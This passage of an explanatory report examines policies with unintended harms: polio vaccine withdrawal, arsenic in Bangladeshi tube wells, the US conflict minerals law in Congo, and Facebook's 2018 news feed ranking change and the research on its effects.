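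The switch was also hard to reverse. The modellers had recommended bringing type 2 vaccine back into routine use if cases passed a certain number, but GPEI's later plans left this option out. The evaluators say it was difficult to return to the trivalent vaccine because production had ended and the containment rules were strict.

### Withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine

GPEI still intends to withdraw the bivalent vaccine, and repeating the mistakes of 2016 would do more harm because type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does. The evaluators recommend waiting until wild polio is gone and no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type has persisted for more than six months. They want manufacturers to keep making the oral vaccines for at least five years after the withdrawal, so that countries have enough for large outbreaks and can reverse the withdrawal if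 necessary.

They also want GPEI to commission a plan B from its critics, and to decide in advance what would count as success or failure and what it will do if the withdrawal fails. GPEI would review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years.

Finally, they suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, then South-East Asia, then the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. This would limit the damage if something went wrong, but it has two drawbacks. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found that small differences in timing between countries add little risk, but that gaps of more than six months could let vaccine virus from countries still using the vaccine spread in countries that have stopped. The regions that went first would also be mostly those where the 2016 switch caused little trouble, so their success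 would not be good evidence that Africa was ready.

GPEI says it has used the evaluation in its plans and WHO's vaccine advisers have endorsed its new conditions for withdrawal. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping type 2 outbreaks. Funding may be the larger obstacle, since donors cut it in 2025 and GPEI has already reduced its field staff in every country it supports.

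## Tube wells and arsenic in Bangladesh

From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh promoted wells so that families would stop drinking dirty surface water. Much of the well water turned out to contain arsenic, which harms people over decades. A second campaign then persuaded families to leave the contaminated wells, and some of them ended up drinking water with the kind of pathogens the wells were meant to avoid.

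### Wells without an arsenic test

A tube well is a pipe about 5 cm wide with a hand pump on top that draws up groundwater, usually from less than 200 m down. Groundwater has far fewer microbes than pond water because the soil filters them out, so UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with Bangladesh's public health engineers to install tube wells across the country. Nobody tested the water for arsenic. According to Smith, Lingas and Rahman, in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (2000), the standard tests left arsenic out because it was not then a recognised problem in water supplies.

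The wells were popular, and in the 1980s private suppliers installed millions more. By the end of the century, about 95% of rural people drank from them, and three-quarters of the wells were privately owned. A government that wanted to change course would have had to persuade millions of owners.

Arsenic takes about ten years to produce its typical skin lesions, which are patches of discoloured skin and hard growths on the palms and soles. The cancers it causes usually take more than twenty. In northern Chile, deaths from arsenic kept rising for 40 years after the period of heaviest exposure began. People who started drinking from a contaminated well in 1975 might therefore have developed the first skin lesions around 1985 and the first cancers after 1995.

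In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first cases of arsenic poisoning in patients from the Indian state of West Bengal, and by 1987 there were several from Bangladesh. Tests confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi wells in 1993. Two years later, researchers at Jadavpur University in Calcutta held a conference to draw attention to the problem. But in 1997 UNICEF reported that it had passed its target of giving 80% of Bangladeshis access to "safe" water, and it treated having a tube well as a proxy for having clean water.

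In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 water samples from 41 districts. Of these, 35% had more than 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre (µg/L), the national limit, and 8.4% had more than 300 µg/L. The survey estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above the national limit, and roughly twice as many were drinking water above WHO's stricter guideline of 10 µg/L. Smith and colleagues quote a higher range of 35 to 77 million people "at risk", which counts everyone in the regions where some wells were contaminated.

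The long-term danger depends on the dose. Studies in other countries suggest that about 1 in 10 people who drink water with 500 µg/L of arsenic for many years may die of cancers it causes. The US National Research Council estimated a combined cancer risk of around 1 in 100 at 50 µg/L.

Smith, who advised WHO in Bangladesh in 1997 and 1998, thought the response was far too slow. Three years after his first visit, the emergency team had reached only a few hundred villages. He and his co-authors wrote that "the worst thing that can possibly be done is nothing", and they wanted action before the surveys were complete.

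### Red wells and green wells

The mass testing campaign began in 1999. Testers checked about five million wells for arsenic, painted 1.4 million of them red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe, and told people not to drink from the red ones. By 2004 about 80% of the population knew that arsenic might be a danger, up from less than 10% in the late 1990s. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011) estimates that 30 to 50% of households with an unsafe shallow well switched to a neighbour's safe one.

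Others switched to deep tube wells, which draw water from older sediments more than 150 m down that are mostly free of arsenic. But a deep well cost about $800, compared with $200 for a shallow one, so there were few of them and many families had to walk to reach one. Some people went back to ponds and other surface water. In its 2004 policy, the government favored surface water over groundwater because of an unfounded fear that the deep water contained arsenic too.

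Researchers had also warned about this danger. In 2003 a team led by Kamalini Lokuge estimated that leaving shallow wells would increase a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by 20%. The team also estimated that arsenic caused only 0.3% of Bangladesh's total disease burden, against 7 to 12% for diarrhoea, but it counted only the effects of arsenic that had strong evidence.

### Neighbours with different wells

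The main study of what happened to children is *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, by the economists Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019). They compared families who had reason to abandon their wells with similar families who had none. Comparing whole districts would have been misleading, because places with and without arsenic also differ in income. But arsenic varies a great deal over short distances, and an estimated 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 m of a clean one, so it was nearly a matter of luck which families in a village had arsenic under their yards.

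The team surveyed households in 162 villages of Barisal, a heavily contaminated district in the south, and tested the shallow well nearest to each home. This gave them records of 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007. In simplified notation, their equation is

Y = α + γH + δE + β(H × E) + θ + ε

Y is 1 if the child died before a given age and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the nearest well had high arsenic, and E is the share of the child's early life that fell after the campaign. β is the extra change in deaths among children whose families had been told to stop using their wells. As in the equation for the sparrow campaign, the other terms account for lasting differences, changes that affected everyone and unexplained variation.

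The estimated increase in deaths before the age of five (β) was 5.2 percentage points, a 46% increase over the 11.1% average in households with clean wells. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8.9 points. The estimated increase in deaths before the age of one was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Two further checks support the explanation. All households with arsenic above the limit had been told to switch wells, and Buchmann and colleagues found no significant difference in child deaths between those with slightly contaminated wells and those with heavily contaminated ones. The increase in child deaths was also largest among families with no deep well within 400 m, while families with several nearby had no measurable increase.

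The size of the effect is harder to accept. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five at the time, or 2.8 of the 11.1 points. To account for the whole increase, it would have had to kill nearly three times as many children as before. Lokuge's 20% increase in diarrhoea would add only about 0.6 points if deaths rose in proportion. Families who fetch water from further away also use less of it, which could spread other infections, but the gap is still large.

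The estimate has also changed over time. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, a 2011 draft by Field, Glennerster and Hussam, put the increase in infant and child deaths at 27%. The 46% figure comes from the 2019 version, and the team reissued the study in 2022 as a working paper titled *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure*. One source of error is that the researchers had to infer who had used a contaminated well. Their two methods, testing the nearest well and asking the family, agreed for only 66% of households.

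### What happens to water on the way home

Deep wells provide very clean water, but people who switch to them could still be worse off because the water seems to become contaminated after it leaves the pump. *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which some villages received community deep wells. The wells reduced people's exposure to arsenic but not the faecal contamination of their drinking water, because the water picked up microbes in transport and perhaps in storage.

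In *Considering Alternate Pathways of Drinking-Water Contamination*, Goel, Bell and colleagues (2020) found one way this can happen. In Matlab, a rural area south-east of Dhaka, half of the people who used deep wells washed their storage containers in surface water, compared with 28% of those who used shallow wells. The researchers suggest that people who walk further for water use bigger containers, which are easier to rinse in a pond than under a pump.

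Moving to a neighbour's green well could expose a family to more faecal bacteria if the well was shallow. The fine sediment that often lies above high-arsenic water also keeps out sewage, and shallow wells with little arsenic are less likely to have this protection. Wu and colleagues compared about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea in Matlab with the arsenic in local wells. Diarrhoea was 11% more likely where shallow wells had between 10 and 50 µg/L than where they had more than 50, and 26% more likely where they had 10 or less. However, only 239 of the shallow wells compared met the national limit, and the researchers had to assume that families used the same well for seven years, although many were switching.

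The most recent evidence is more favourable to deep wells. *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (Goel, Ziade and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,744 households in Matlab, visited in 2018 and 2019. Diarrhoea was 17% less common among young children whose families used deep wells (interval 4 to 29%), and families who fetched the water from outside their compound had no higher risk. This doesn't refute the Barisal study, because the conditions were different. Earlier research found that people in Matlab walked an average of only 63 m to a deep well, whereas the harm in Barisal was greatest where there was no deep well within 400 m. The Matlab study also measured illness rather than deaths, and took place nearly twenty years after the campaign.

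So the advice to stop using red wells probably led to children's deaths in places where other water sources were distant or dirty. It is much less likely to have done so where a deep well was close by. Nobody has a reliable estimate for the whole country.

### A fast risk against a slow one

The benefit of leaving a contaminated well took much longer to measure. In November 2025, Fen Wu of New York University and colleagues published a study in JAMA of 10,977 adults in Araihazar, near Dhaka, who had enrolled between 2000 and 2002. HealthDay's *Reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality* (2025) says they tracked the arsenic in participants' urine until 2018. Arsenic levels fell by about half on average. Particle.news' *Cutting Arsenic in Drinking Water Halves Chronic-Disease Mortality, Landmark Bangladesh Study Finds* reports that people whose exposure dropped had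 a 54% lower risk of dying from chronic disease. Their risk of death was 57% lower for cardiovascular disease and 49% lower for cancer. Columbia Public Health, whose researchers took part, adds that larger drops in arsenic went with larger reductions in risk, and that people who kept drinking high-arsenic water saw no reduction.

These people were not randomly assigned to clean water. Buchmann and colleagues had criticised earlier research on the same group because the cleanest wells in Araihazar were in richer villages, where families owned 42% more. Measuring how each person's exposure changed only partly solves this problem, because people in those villages could also switch to cleaner wells more easily. But wealth alone is unlikely to explain a halving of deaths, and researchers already knew from the cancers in Taiwan and Chile that arsenic kills.

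The Barisal study seems to contradict this. After 2000, but not before, older adults in households with contaminated wells had a 27% higher risk of dying in any given year than their neighbours. The economists conclude that arsenic had done adults little harm and that switching water sources had done them some harm. But the same pattern would appear if arsenic took twenty years or more to kill, because most of the wells dated from the 1970s to the 1990s. The team also obtained ages at death from only 53% of households. The cohort study is therefore better evidence about adults, though the Barisal study is better for children.

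The two risks can be roughly compared in years of life. If a move raises a child's risk of dying by d, and each child who dies loses 60 years of life, the average loss is 60d years per birth. The central estimate from Barisal gives 60 × 0.052, or about 3.1 years. The bottom of the interval gives about 0.8 years, and Lokuge's 20% gives 0.3. The move is worthwhile only if drinking less arsenic adds more than this to the average life.

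Suppose each death from cancer shortens a life by 15 years. Giving up a well with 50 µg/L, where the risk is 1 in 100, then adds an average of 0.15 years to each person's life. Giving up one with 500 µg/L, where the risk is 1 in 10, adds 1.5 years. Both figures are too low because they leave out heart disease, which the cohort study suggests matters a great deal. Even so, staying may well have been better for a family with young children if their well was just over the limit and the only alternative was a pond or a distant pump. A family whose well had 500 µg/L had a much stronger reason to give it up, but the testers painted both wells red.

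Buchmann and colleagues suggest that at least young children should keep drinking from shallow wells where no other source is as convenient and free of microbes. The main objection is that arsenic may also harm children's brains. Columbia Magazine reports research in which sustained exposure lowered children's IQ scores by five to six points, an effect that scientists believe is permanent. Buchmann and colleagues doubt such findings for the same reason they doubt the earlier data on deaths in Araihazar. Families with a deep well close to home don't have to choose between arsenic and microbes.

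### Whether the wells did more harm than good

The case for the original programme rests on a large fall in deaths from diarrhoea. In the 1970s diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 infants, and by the time of Wu and colleagues' study it killed 13. But infant deaths from all other causes fell by half over the same period, from 104 to 52 per 1,000, so many other things were improving too. Oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment that replaces the fluid a child loses, became widely available, and nutrition and hygiene got better.

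*Effects of Source- versus Household Contamination of Tubewell Water on Child Diarrhea* describes studies from the 1970s that found no less cholera or other diarrhoeal disease among people who drank from tube wells than among people who drank dirty surface water. According to *Impact of tubewell access and tubewell depth on childhood diarrhea*, the wells' contribution to the fall in deaths is unclear.

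This makes it difficult to argue that both campaigns did great harm, because leaving the shallow wells could not have raised child deaths by 46% unless the wells had been saving many lives. The argument works only if going back to surface water was more dangerous than never having stopped drinking it. That may be so, because families had largely given up filtering and treating surface water once they had a pump in the yard.

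The programme probably did no net harm if the wells caused even a modest share of the fall in infant deaths from diarrhoea, but nobody has established that they did. If 1% of the 21 million people drinking water above the arsenic limit eventually died of cancer, that would be 210,000 deaths. The true toll would probably be higher, since many wells had far more than 50 µg/L and arsenic also causes heart disease. Suppose the wells caused a tenth of the fall in infant deaths, or 2.3 per 1,000 births. With three million births a year, they would save about 7,000 infants annually and about 210,000 over 30 years. An infant who dies also loses several times as many years of life as an adult who dies of cancer.

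Testing the wells could have prevented most of the arsenic deaths. *Risk Assessment of Arsenic Mitigation Options in Bangladesh* reports that 29% of the wells in the affected areas exceeded the national arsenic limit, so most families could have kept theirs. Nearly all the contaminated wells were within 100 m of a clean one, so many of the other families could have shared a neighbour's well from the start.

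## The US conflict minerals law and violence in Congo

In 2010 the US Congress passed a law meant to weaken armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) by cutting their income from minerals. The law only required companies to report on their suppliers, but many stopped buying from the region. Armed groups that had lived off the mines then had reason to rob villages or fight over other mines. Most statistical studies find that violence increased, mainly in areas with gold, although the law's defenders dispute the comparisons.

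### From reporting to boycott

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, covers gold and the "3Ts": tin, tantalum and tungsten. Advocacy groups, chiefly the Enough Project and Global Witness, had lobbied for it. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, must ask where the minerals in their products come from. If the minerals may come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country, the companies must investigate the supply chain and whether it benefits armed groups. The law does not ban companies from buying these minerals.

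The SEC finished its rule only in August 2012, and the first reports were due in June 2014, but buyers reacted much sooner. Tracing minerals was costly and uncertain. The DRC supplied a tiny share of the world's gold, tin and tungsten, and about 15% of its coltan, the ore of tantalum, so many companies bought elsewhere (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018, *More legislation, more violence?*). From April 2011, a coalition that included Apple, Dell and Microsoft refused tin, tantalum and tungsten from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there. Chinese buyers stayed but paid much less.

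Gold largely escaped the boycott because it is easy to smuggle and most of it went to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia. Satellite images showed deforestation slowing around 3T mines but not around gold mines, which suggests that only 3T mining had slowed.

In September 2010, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining (small-scale mining, mostly by hand) in three eastern provinces. The ban lasted six months. Its official purpose was to deal with conflict minerals, but some scholars argue that the government wanted control over unregistered miners. If Kabila would have imposed the ban without the US law, then the law did not cause the ban's effects.

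Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), assess the law regularly. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of these assessments, counts the ban as a response to the law, but the SEC's staff objected that nobody had shown that it was. Whether it was affects nearly every estimate of the law's effects, because researchers use the ban's boundaries to decide which places the law affected most. A six-month ban is unlikely to explain violence several years later, but it may explain some of the violence in 2010 and 2011.

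### Why a poorer armed group can be more dangerous

The American economist Mancur Olson distinguished between roving bandits, who take what they can and move on, and stationary bandits, who expect to stay. A stationary bandit can tax the same people again next month, so he has reason to protect them from other robbers and leave them enough to keep working.

A simple calculation shows how a boycott can upset this arrangement. Suppose an armed group collects T a month from a mine and has a probability s of still controlling it a month later. Its expected income is T + sT + s²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − s). Looting the area brings in L immediately but ends the taxes. The group does better to tax as long as

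T/(1 − s) > L

If T is $1,000 and s is 0.95, the taxes are worth $20,000, and the group has no reason to loot the area for $15,000. If a boycott halves the taxes, they are worth only $10,000 and looting pays better. The same happens if the taxes stay at $1,000 but the threat from rivals lowers s to 0.9. In both cases the group ends up poorer, as Congress intended, but the civilians lose their property.

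*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) used data on armed actors in 650 places in eastern Congo from 1995 onwards to study stationary bandits, who settle in a place, tax it and protect it. In 2000, speculation over demand for the PlayStation 2 games console pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Armed actors then settled at coltan mines, where they taxed the output and provided protection. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, but gold is easy to conceal, so when the gold price rose, armed actors settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, and taxed people there. Households were better off under a stationary bandit from a local militia or the Congolese army, but not under one from an outside group, so not every village would have lost a useful protector if its bandit had left.

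Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied a military operation that stopped rebels in the DRC from taxing certain villages. The rebels began to plunder the people they had taxed. This did not happen where the state negotiated with rebels instead, although negotiating encouraged new rebel groups to form. A boycott is less forceful than a military operation, but it also makes taxing a mine less worthwhile.

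Armed groups could also fight for gold, adapting to the boycott much as publishers and political parties later adapted to Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed. Miners who lost their jobs may have joined the armed groups. According to GAO, *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) found that the number of workers at 3T mines fell by 42 to 51%.

### Estimates of the effect

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) was the first statistical study of the violence. It used the locations of 659 mines and reports of conflict from 2004 to 2012 to compare affected territories (administrative units one level below provinces) with others before and after the law passed in July 2010. It estimated that the law increased the probability of looting by at least 143%, and found that battles shifted towards gold areas.

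Stoop and colleagues repeated the study with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. They counted 27 of 70 territories as affected: the 22 in the provinces with the mining ban, and five others on a US government map of conflict mining zones. In simplified notation, their equation is

V = δ + μ + β₁D + β₂(D × T) + β₃(D × G) + controls + ε

V is 1 if a territory had an event such as a battle in a given month, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for affected territories from July 2010 onwards, and T and G are the numbers of 3T and gold mines. As in the equation for the sparrow campaign, δ accounts for lasting differences between places and μ for anything that affected all of them at the same time. The controls include mineral prices, rainfall and recent fighting nearby. β₃ measures how much larger the increase in violence was for each additional gold mine.

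Every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a battle. An affected territory had 47 gold mines on average, which implies an increase of 5.6 points, or 44% over the earlier level of 12.7%. The same calculation gives increases of 51% for looting and 28% for violence against civilians. Territories without gold mines had no significant increase in any of the three.

With data up to 2012, looting had increased by 89% in the average affected territory. With data up to 2015, that general increase was no longer statistically significant, but the link with gold mines remained. The initial rise in looting may therefore have faded while conflict over gold continued.

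All these estimates will be too low if the law pushed armed groups or miners into the territories used for comparison. Bloem avoided this problem by comparing the DRC with other countries, and found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled through 2016. But his estimate may include the effects of other events in the DRC after 2010.

GAO extended the comparison between territories to 2022. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, a violent event was 43 to 95% more likely in a given month than before the law, depending on the model. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) estimated the increase at 69%, and at 102% for battles alone, in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*. They work for the US government and use nearly the same data and model as GAO, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

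The boycott may also have caused deaths from causes other than violence. Up to 16% of the DRC's population depends on artisanal mining, and families without wages have less to spend on food and medicine. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea studied infant mortality in a 2016 paper. *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, from eCALS at the University of Wisconsin, reports that this paper and the study of violence found that the law had affected both health and security.

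### The case for the law

Defenders of the law argue that cutting armed groups off from the mines was worth some hardship, and evidence suggests the law partly achieved this for the 3Ts. The US State Department reported in 2017 that efforts to trace minerals had reduced the presence of armed groups around 3T mines. UN investigators also found that armed groups had fewer opportunities to profit from these minerals as tracing spread. Inspectors who visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, soldiers or armed criminals interfering at 35% of 3T sites, compared with 55% of gold sites. Some of that gap may have existed before the law.

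Making mines safer does not necessarily make villages safer. In a 2020 study, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers but did not feel more secure. In 2022 Global Witness, which had lobbied for the law, reported that the most widely used scheme had certified minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups.

The statistical study most favourable to the law is by Bok Baik and colleagues (2024). They found that after companies began to file reports in 2014, conflict in the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Within the DRC, conflict became less likely in 3T territories and more likely in gold territories. Rockmore and colleagues point out that the study's data begin in 2010, when the law had already changed behaviour. If the boycott increased violence between 2010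 and 2013, some of the later fall may be a recovery from that increase.

This objection is sound, but the 2014 comparison can still help in deciding whether Congress should repeal the law now, which is a different question from whether it should have passed it. Companies have already paid to set up tracing schemes, and repeal would not undo the violence of the early years. What happened after reporting began may therefore be more relevant to repeal than what happened in 2010.

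GAO's results are also slightly more favorable to the law than its conclusions are. Among affected territories, those with the fewest and the most 3T mines had less violence than territories with none. Rockmore and colleagues describe the same result as an increase, but the coefficients in their table are negative. Territories with a number of mines in between showed no clear change, so it is hard to tell whether the pattern is due to the law or to chance.

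### No untouched territory

In a letter printed with GAO's report, the SEC's staff criticized the researchers' method. The law applied to all of eastern Congo, leaving no unaffected area there for comparison, so researchers instead compare places where they expect a large effect with places where they expect a small one. Armed groups were already strong in the places where researchers expected a large effect, and violence might have increased more there than elsewhere even without the law.

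GAO replied that violence in the two kinds of territory had followed similar trends before July 2010, and that studies of different periods had reached similar results. But it changed its wording to describe associations instead of causes.

A rebellion by an armed group called M23 in 2012 and 2013 is the most obvious rival explanation. GAO's answer to it is weak, because the studies of the law's early effects all cover periods that include 2012. But the SEC's staff describe the rebellion's violence as concentrated around the city of Goma, and GAO lists no artisanal gold mines in Goma or the surrounding territory of Nyiragongo. The rebellion could therefore have inflated the overall increase, but it does not easily explain why violence increased more where there was more gold.

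Another possible explanation is the price of gold, which more than tripled between 2004 and 2015 after adjusting for inflation. In the models, a price rise can have more effect in territories with more mines, but the effect per mine is the same everywhere. In reality, a gold mine probably attracts more fighting where armed groups are strong. However, the price was already rising sharply before 2010, while violence in the affected territories was not yet trending upwards.

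Better reporting could also create a false increase in recorded violence if the law drew attention to mining areas. GAO cites a comparison of the conflict database with villagers' memories. The two matched closely for 2008 and 2009, but the database missed events in 2010 and 2011, which would make the early increase look too small. From 2017 a new monitoring group, the Kivu Security Tracker, added many reports, but leaving out events that only it recorded barely changed the results.

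The law therefore probably backfired in gold areas, though the exact percentages are very uncertain. There is stronger evidence that it failed to reduce violence overall. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected a reporting rule alone to reduce violence, because armed groups also get money from roadblocks, timber and kidnapping, and many formed over land, ethnic tensions or the ambitions of neighbouring states.

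### The war since 2021

M23 returned in November 2021 with support from the Rwandan army, according to UN investigators. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), which attacks the law, reported that thousands of people died in eastern Congo between January and March 2025. These deaths are poor evidence against section 1502, because Rwanda's role gives the war a cause separate from the law. No statistical evaluation covers them either. The Kivu Security Tracker went offline in 2023, so even the estimates Rockmore and colleagues published in April 2026 stop at 2022.

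GAO's duty to assess the law ended with its 2024 report. The rule was still in force then, but the SEC's staff had said in 2017 that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the more detailed part of their reports. In total, 1,017 companies filed reports in 2023. Of those that investigated their supply chains in depth, an estimated 62% could not determine where their minerals came from. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that checks on 3T minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and six months later that M23 and other armed groups still controlled the trade there.

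## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed the algorithm behind its News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where users spend most of their time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He said research had found that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. That April Mosseri, the head of News Feed, restated the aim as less "consuming media in isolation" (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, 2018).

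Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Managers feared that users would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal company documents.

The feed is an AI policy agent. Staff choose its goal, but software applies that goal separately to each of Facebook's users, who numbered nearly three billion by 2021.

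### How the feed chooses between posts

Each time a user opens the app, the software estimates how likely that person is to like, comment on or share each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the probability of an action and w is the number of points it earns. The software estimates p from past behaviour, but people set w. The predictions use more than 10,000 signals, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report that also draws on internal documents.

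Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The table applies these weights to two posts, with invented probabilities.

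| Action | Points | Friend's holiday photo | Article on a divisive subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.14 |

If every action earned one point, the photo would score 0.23 and the article 0.11. With Facebook's weights, the article scores much higher than the photo, mostly because of the comments. Even if all the article's emoji reactions were angry and Facebook stopped counting anger, it would still lead by 0.94 to 0.60. But a multiplier of two for friends would raise the photo to 1.20 and put it ahead again. Hagey and Horwitz do not report the size of the multipliers, so we cannot tell from the published weights alone how often divisive posts scored higher.

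Engagement was a poor proxy for meaningful contact, because an insult and a condolence can both count as comments. It was also easy to game, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

### What Facebook's own researchers found

Facebook's data scientists soon became worried about reshared posts, where they found misinformation and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent". One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. This created a feedback loop in which posts that were likely to be reshared reached more people who could reshare them.

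In 2019 the data scientists also confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The angry emoji can explain only some of the harm, though it became the best-known part of the story. The weights on comments and reshares probably mattered more. According to a 2020 document, users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3% as much as the likes. Facebook had also introduced the five-point weight in 2017, before the change to MSI.

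Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things nearly all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

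In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% after the change, and attributed the rise to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India also complained.

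This evidence is testimony from sources with their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may well prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but the clashes over Catalan independence at the start of that period, in 2017, could explain the rise. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's researchers took them seriously.

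The change did some good. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had become worse.

### Slow repairs

Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed counting anger for less than other emotions, but the company rejected a worldwide change. In 2020 it reduced every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it cut anger to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. This finding is the most direct evidence that the weights caused some of the harm, although Merrill and Oremus do not describe the comparison behind it.

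In the spring of 2020, Facebook also reduced the effect of downstream MSI on posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending this to other subjects. She recorded Zuckerberg's answer that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". So the company was judging a proposed fix to a faulty proxy by its effect on that same proxy.

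Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the reporting by saying that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but a ranking change can still worsen divisions it didn't cause. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

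### The 2020 election experiments

The largest outside test of Facebook's feed was a set of experiments that Meta, its parent company, ran with academics around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared participants who kept their usual feed with others who saw the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but nearly halved the share of uncivil content. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

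In a companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some participants' feeds for three months. The researchers recruited from a pool of 193,880 consenting adults, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Without reshares, people saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation did not detectably change. Another team cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

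These results count against the idea that the ranking of a user's feed quickly changes their politics. They are weaker evidence about the 2018 change, because none of the experiments compared the feeds of 2017 and 2018. Facebook had also weakened the most criticised parts of the formula by the time the experiments began. It had reduced downstream MSI for civic posts that spring, and stopped counting angry reactions the month the experiments started.

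Meta also changed the usual feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that this share was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered it by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The changes could therefore account for about half of the algorithm's apparent benefit, but not all of it. This comparison is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

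Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

A more basic objection is that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did when it was on. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to asking people who have studied a language for years to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that would not mean the lessons had taught them nothing.

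### Experiments on other feeds

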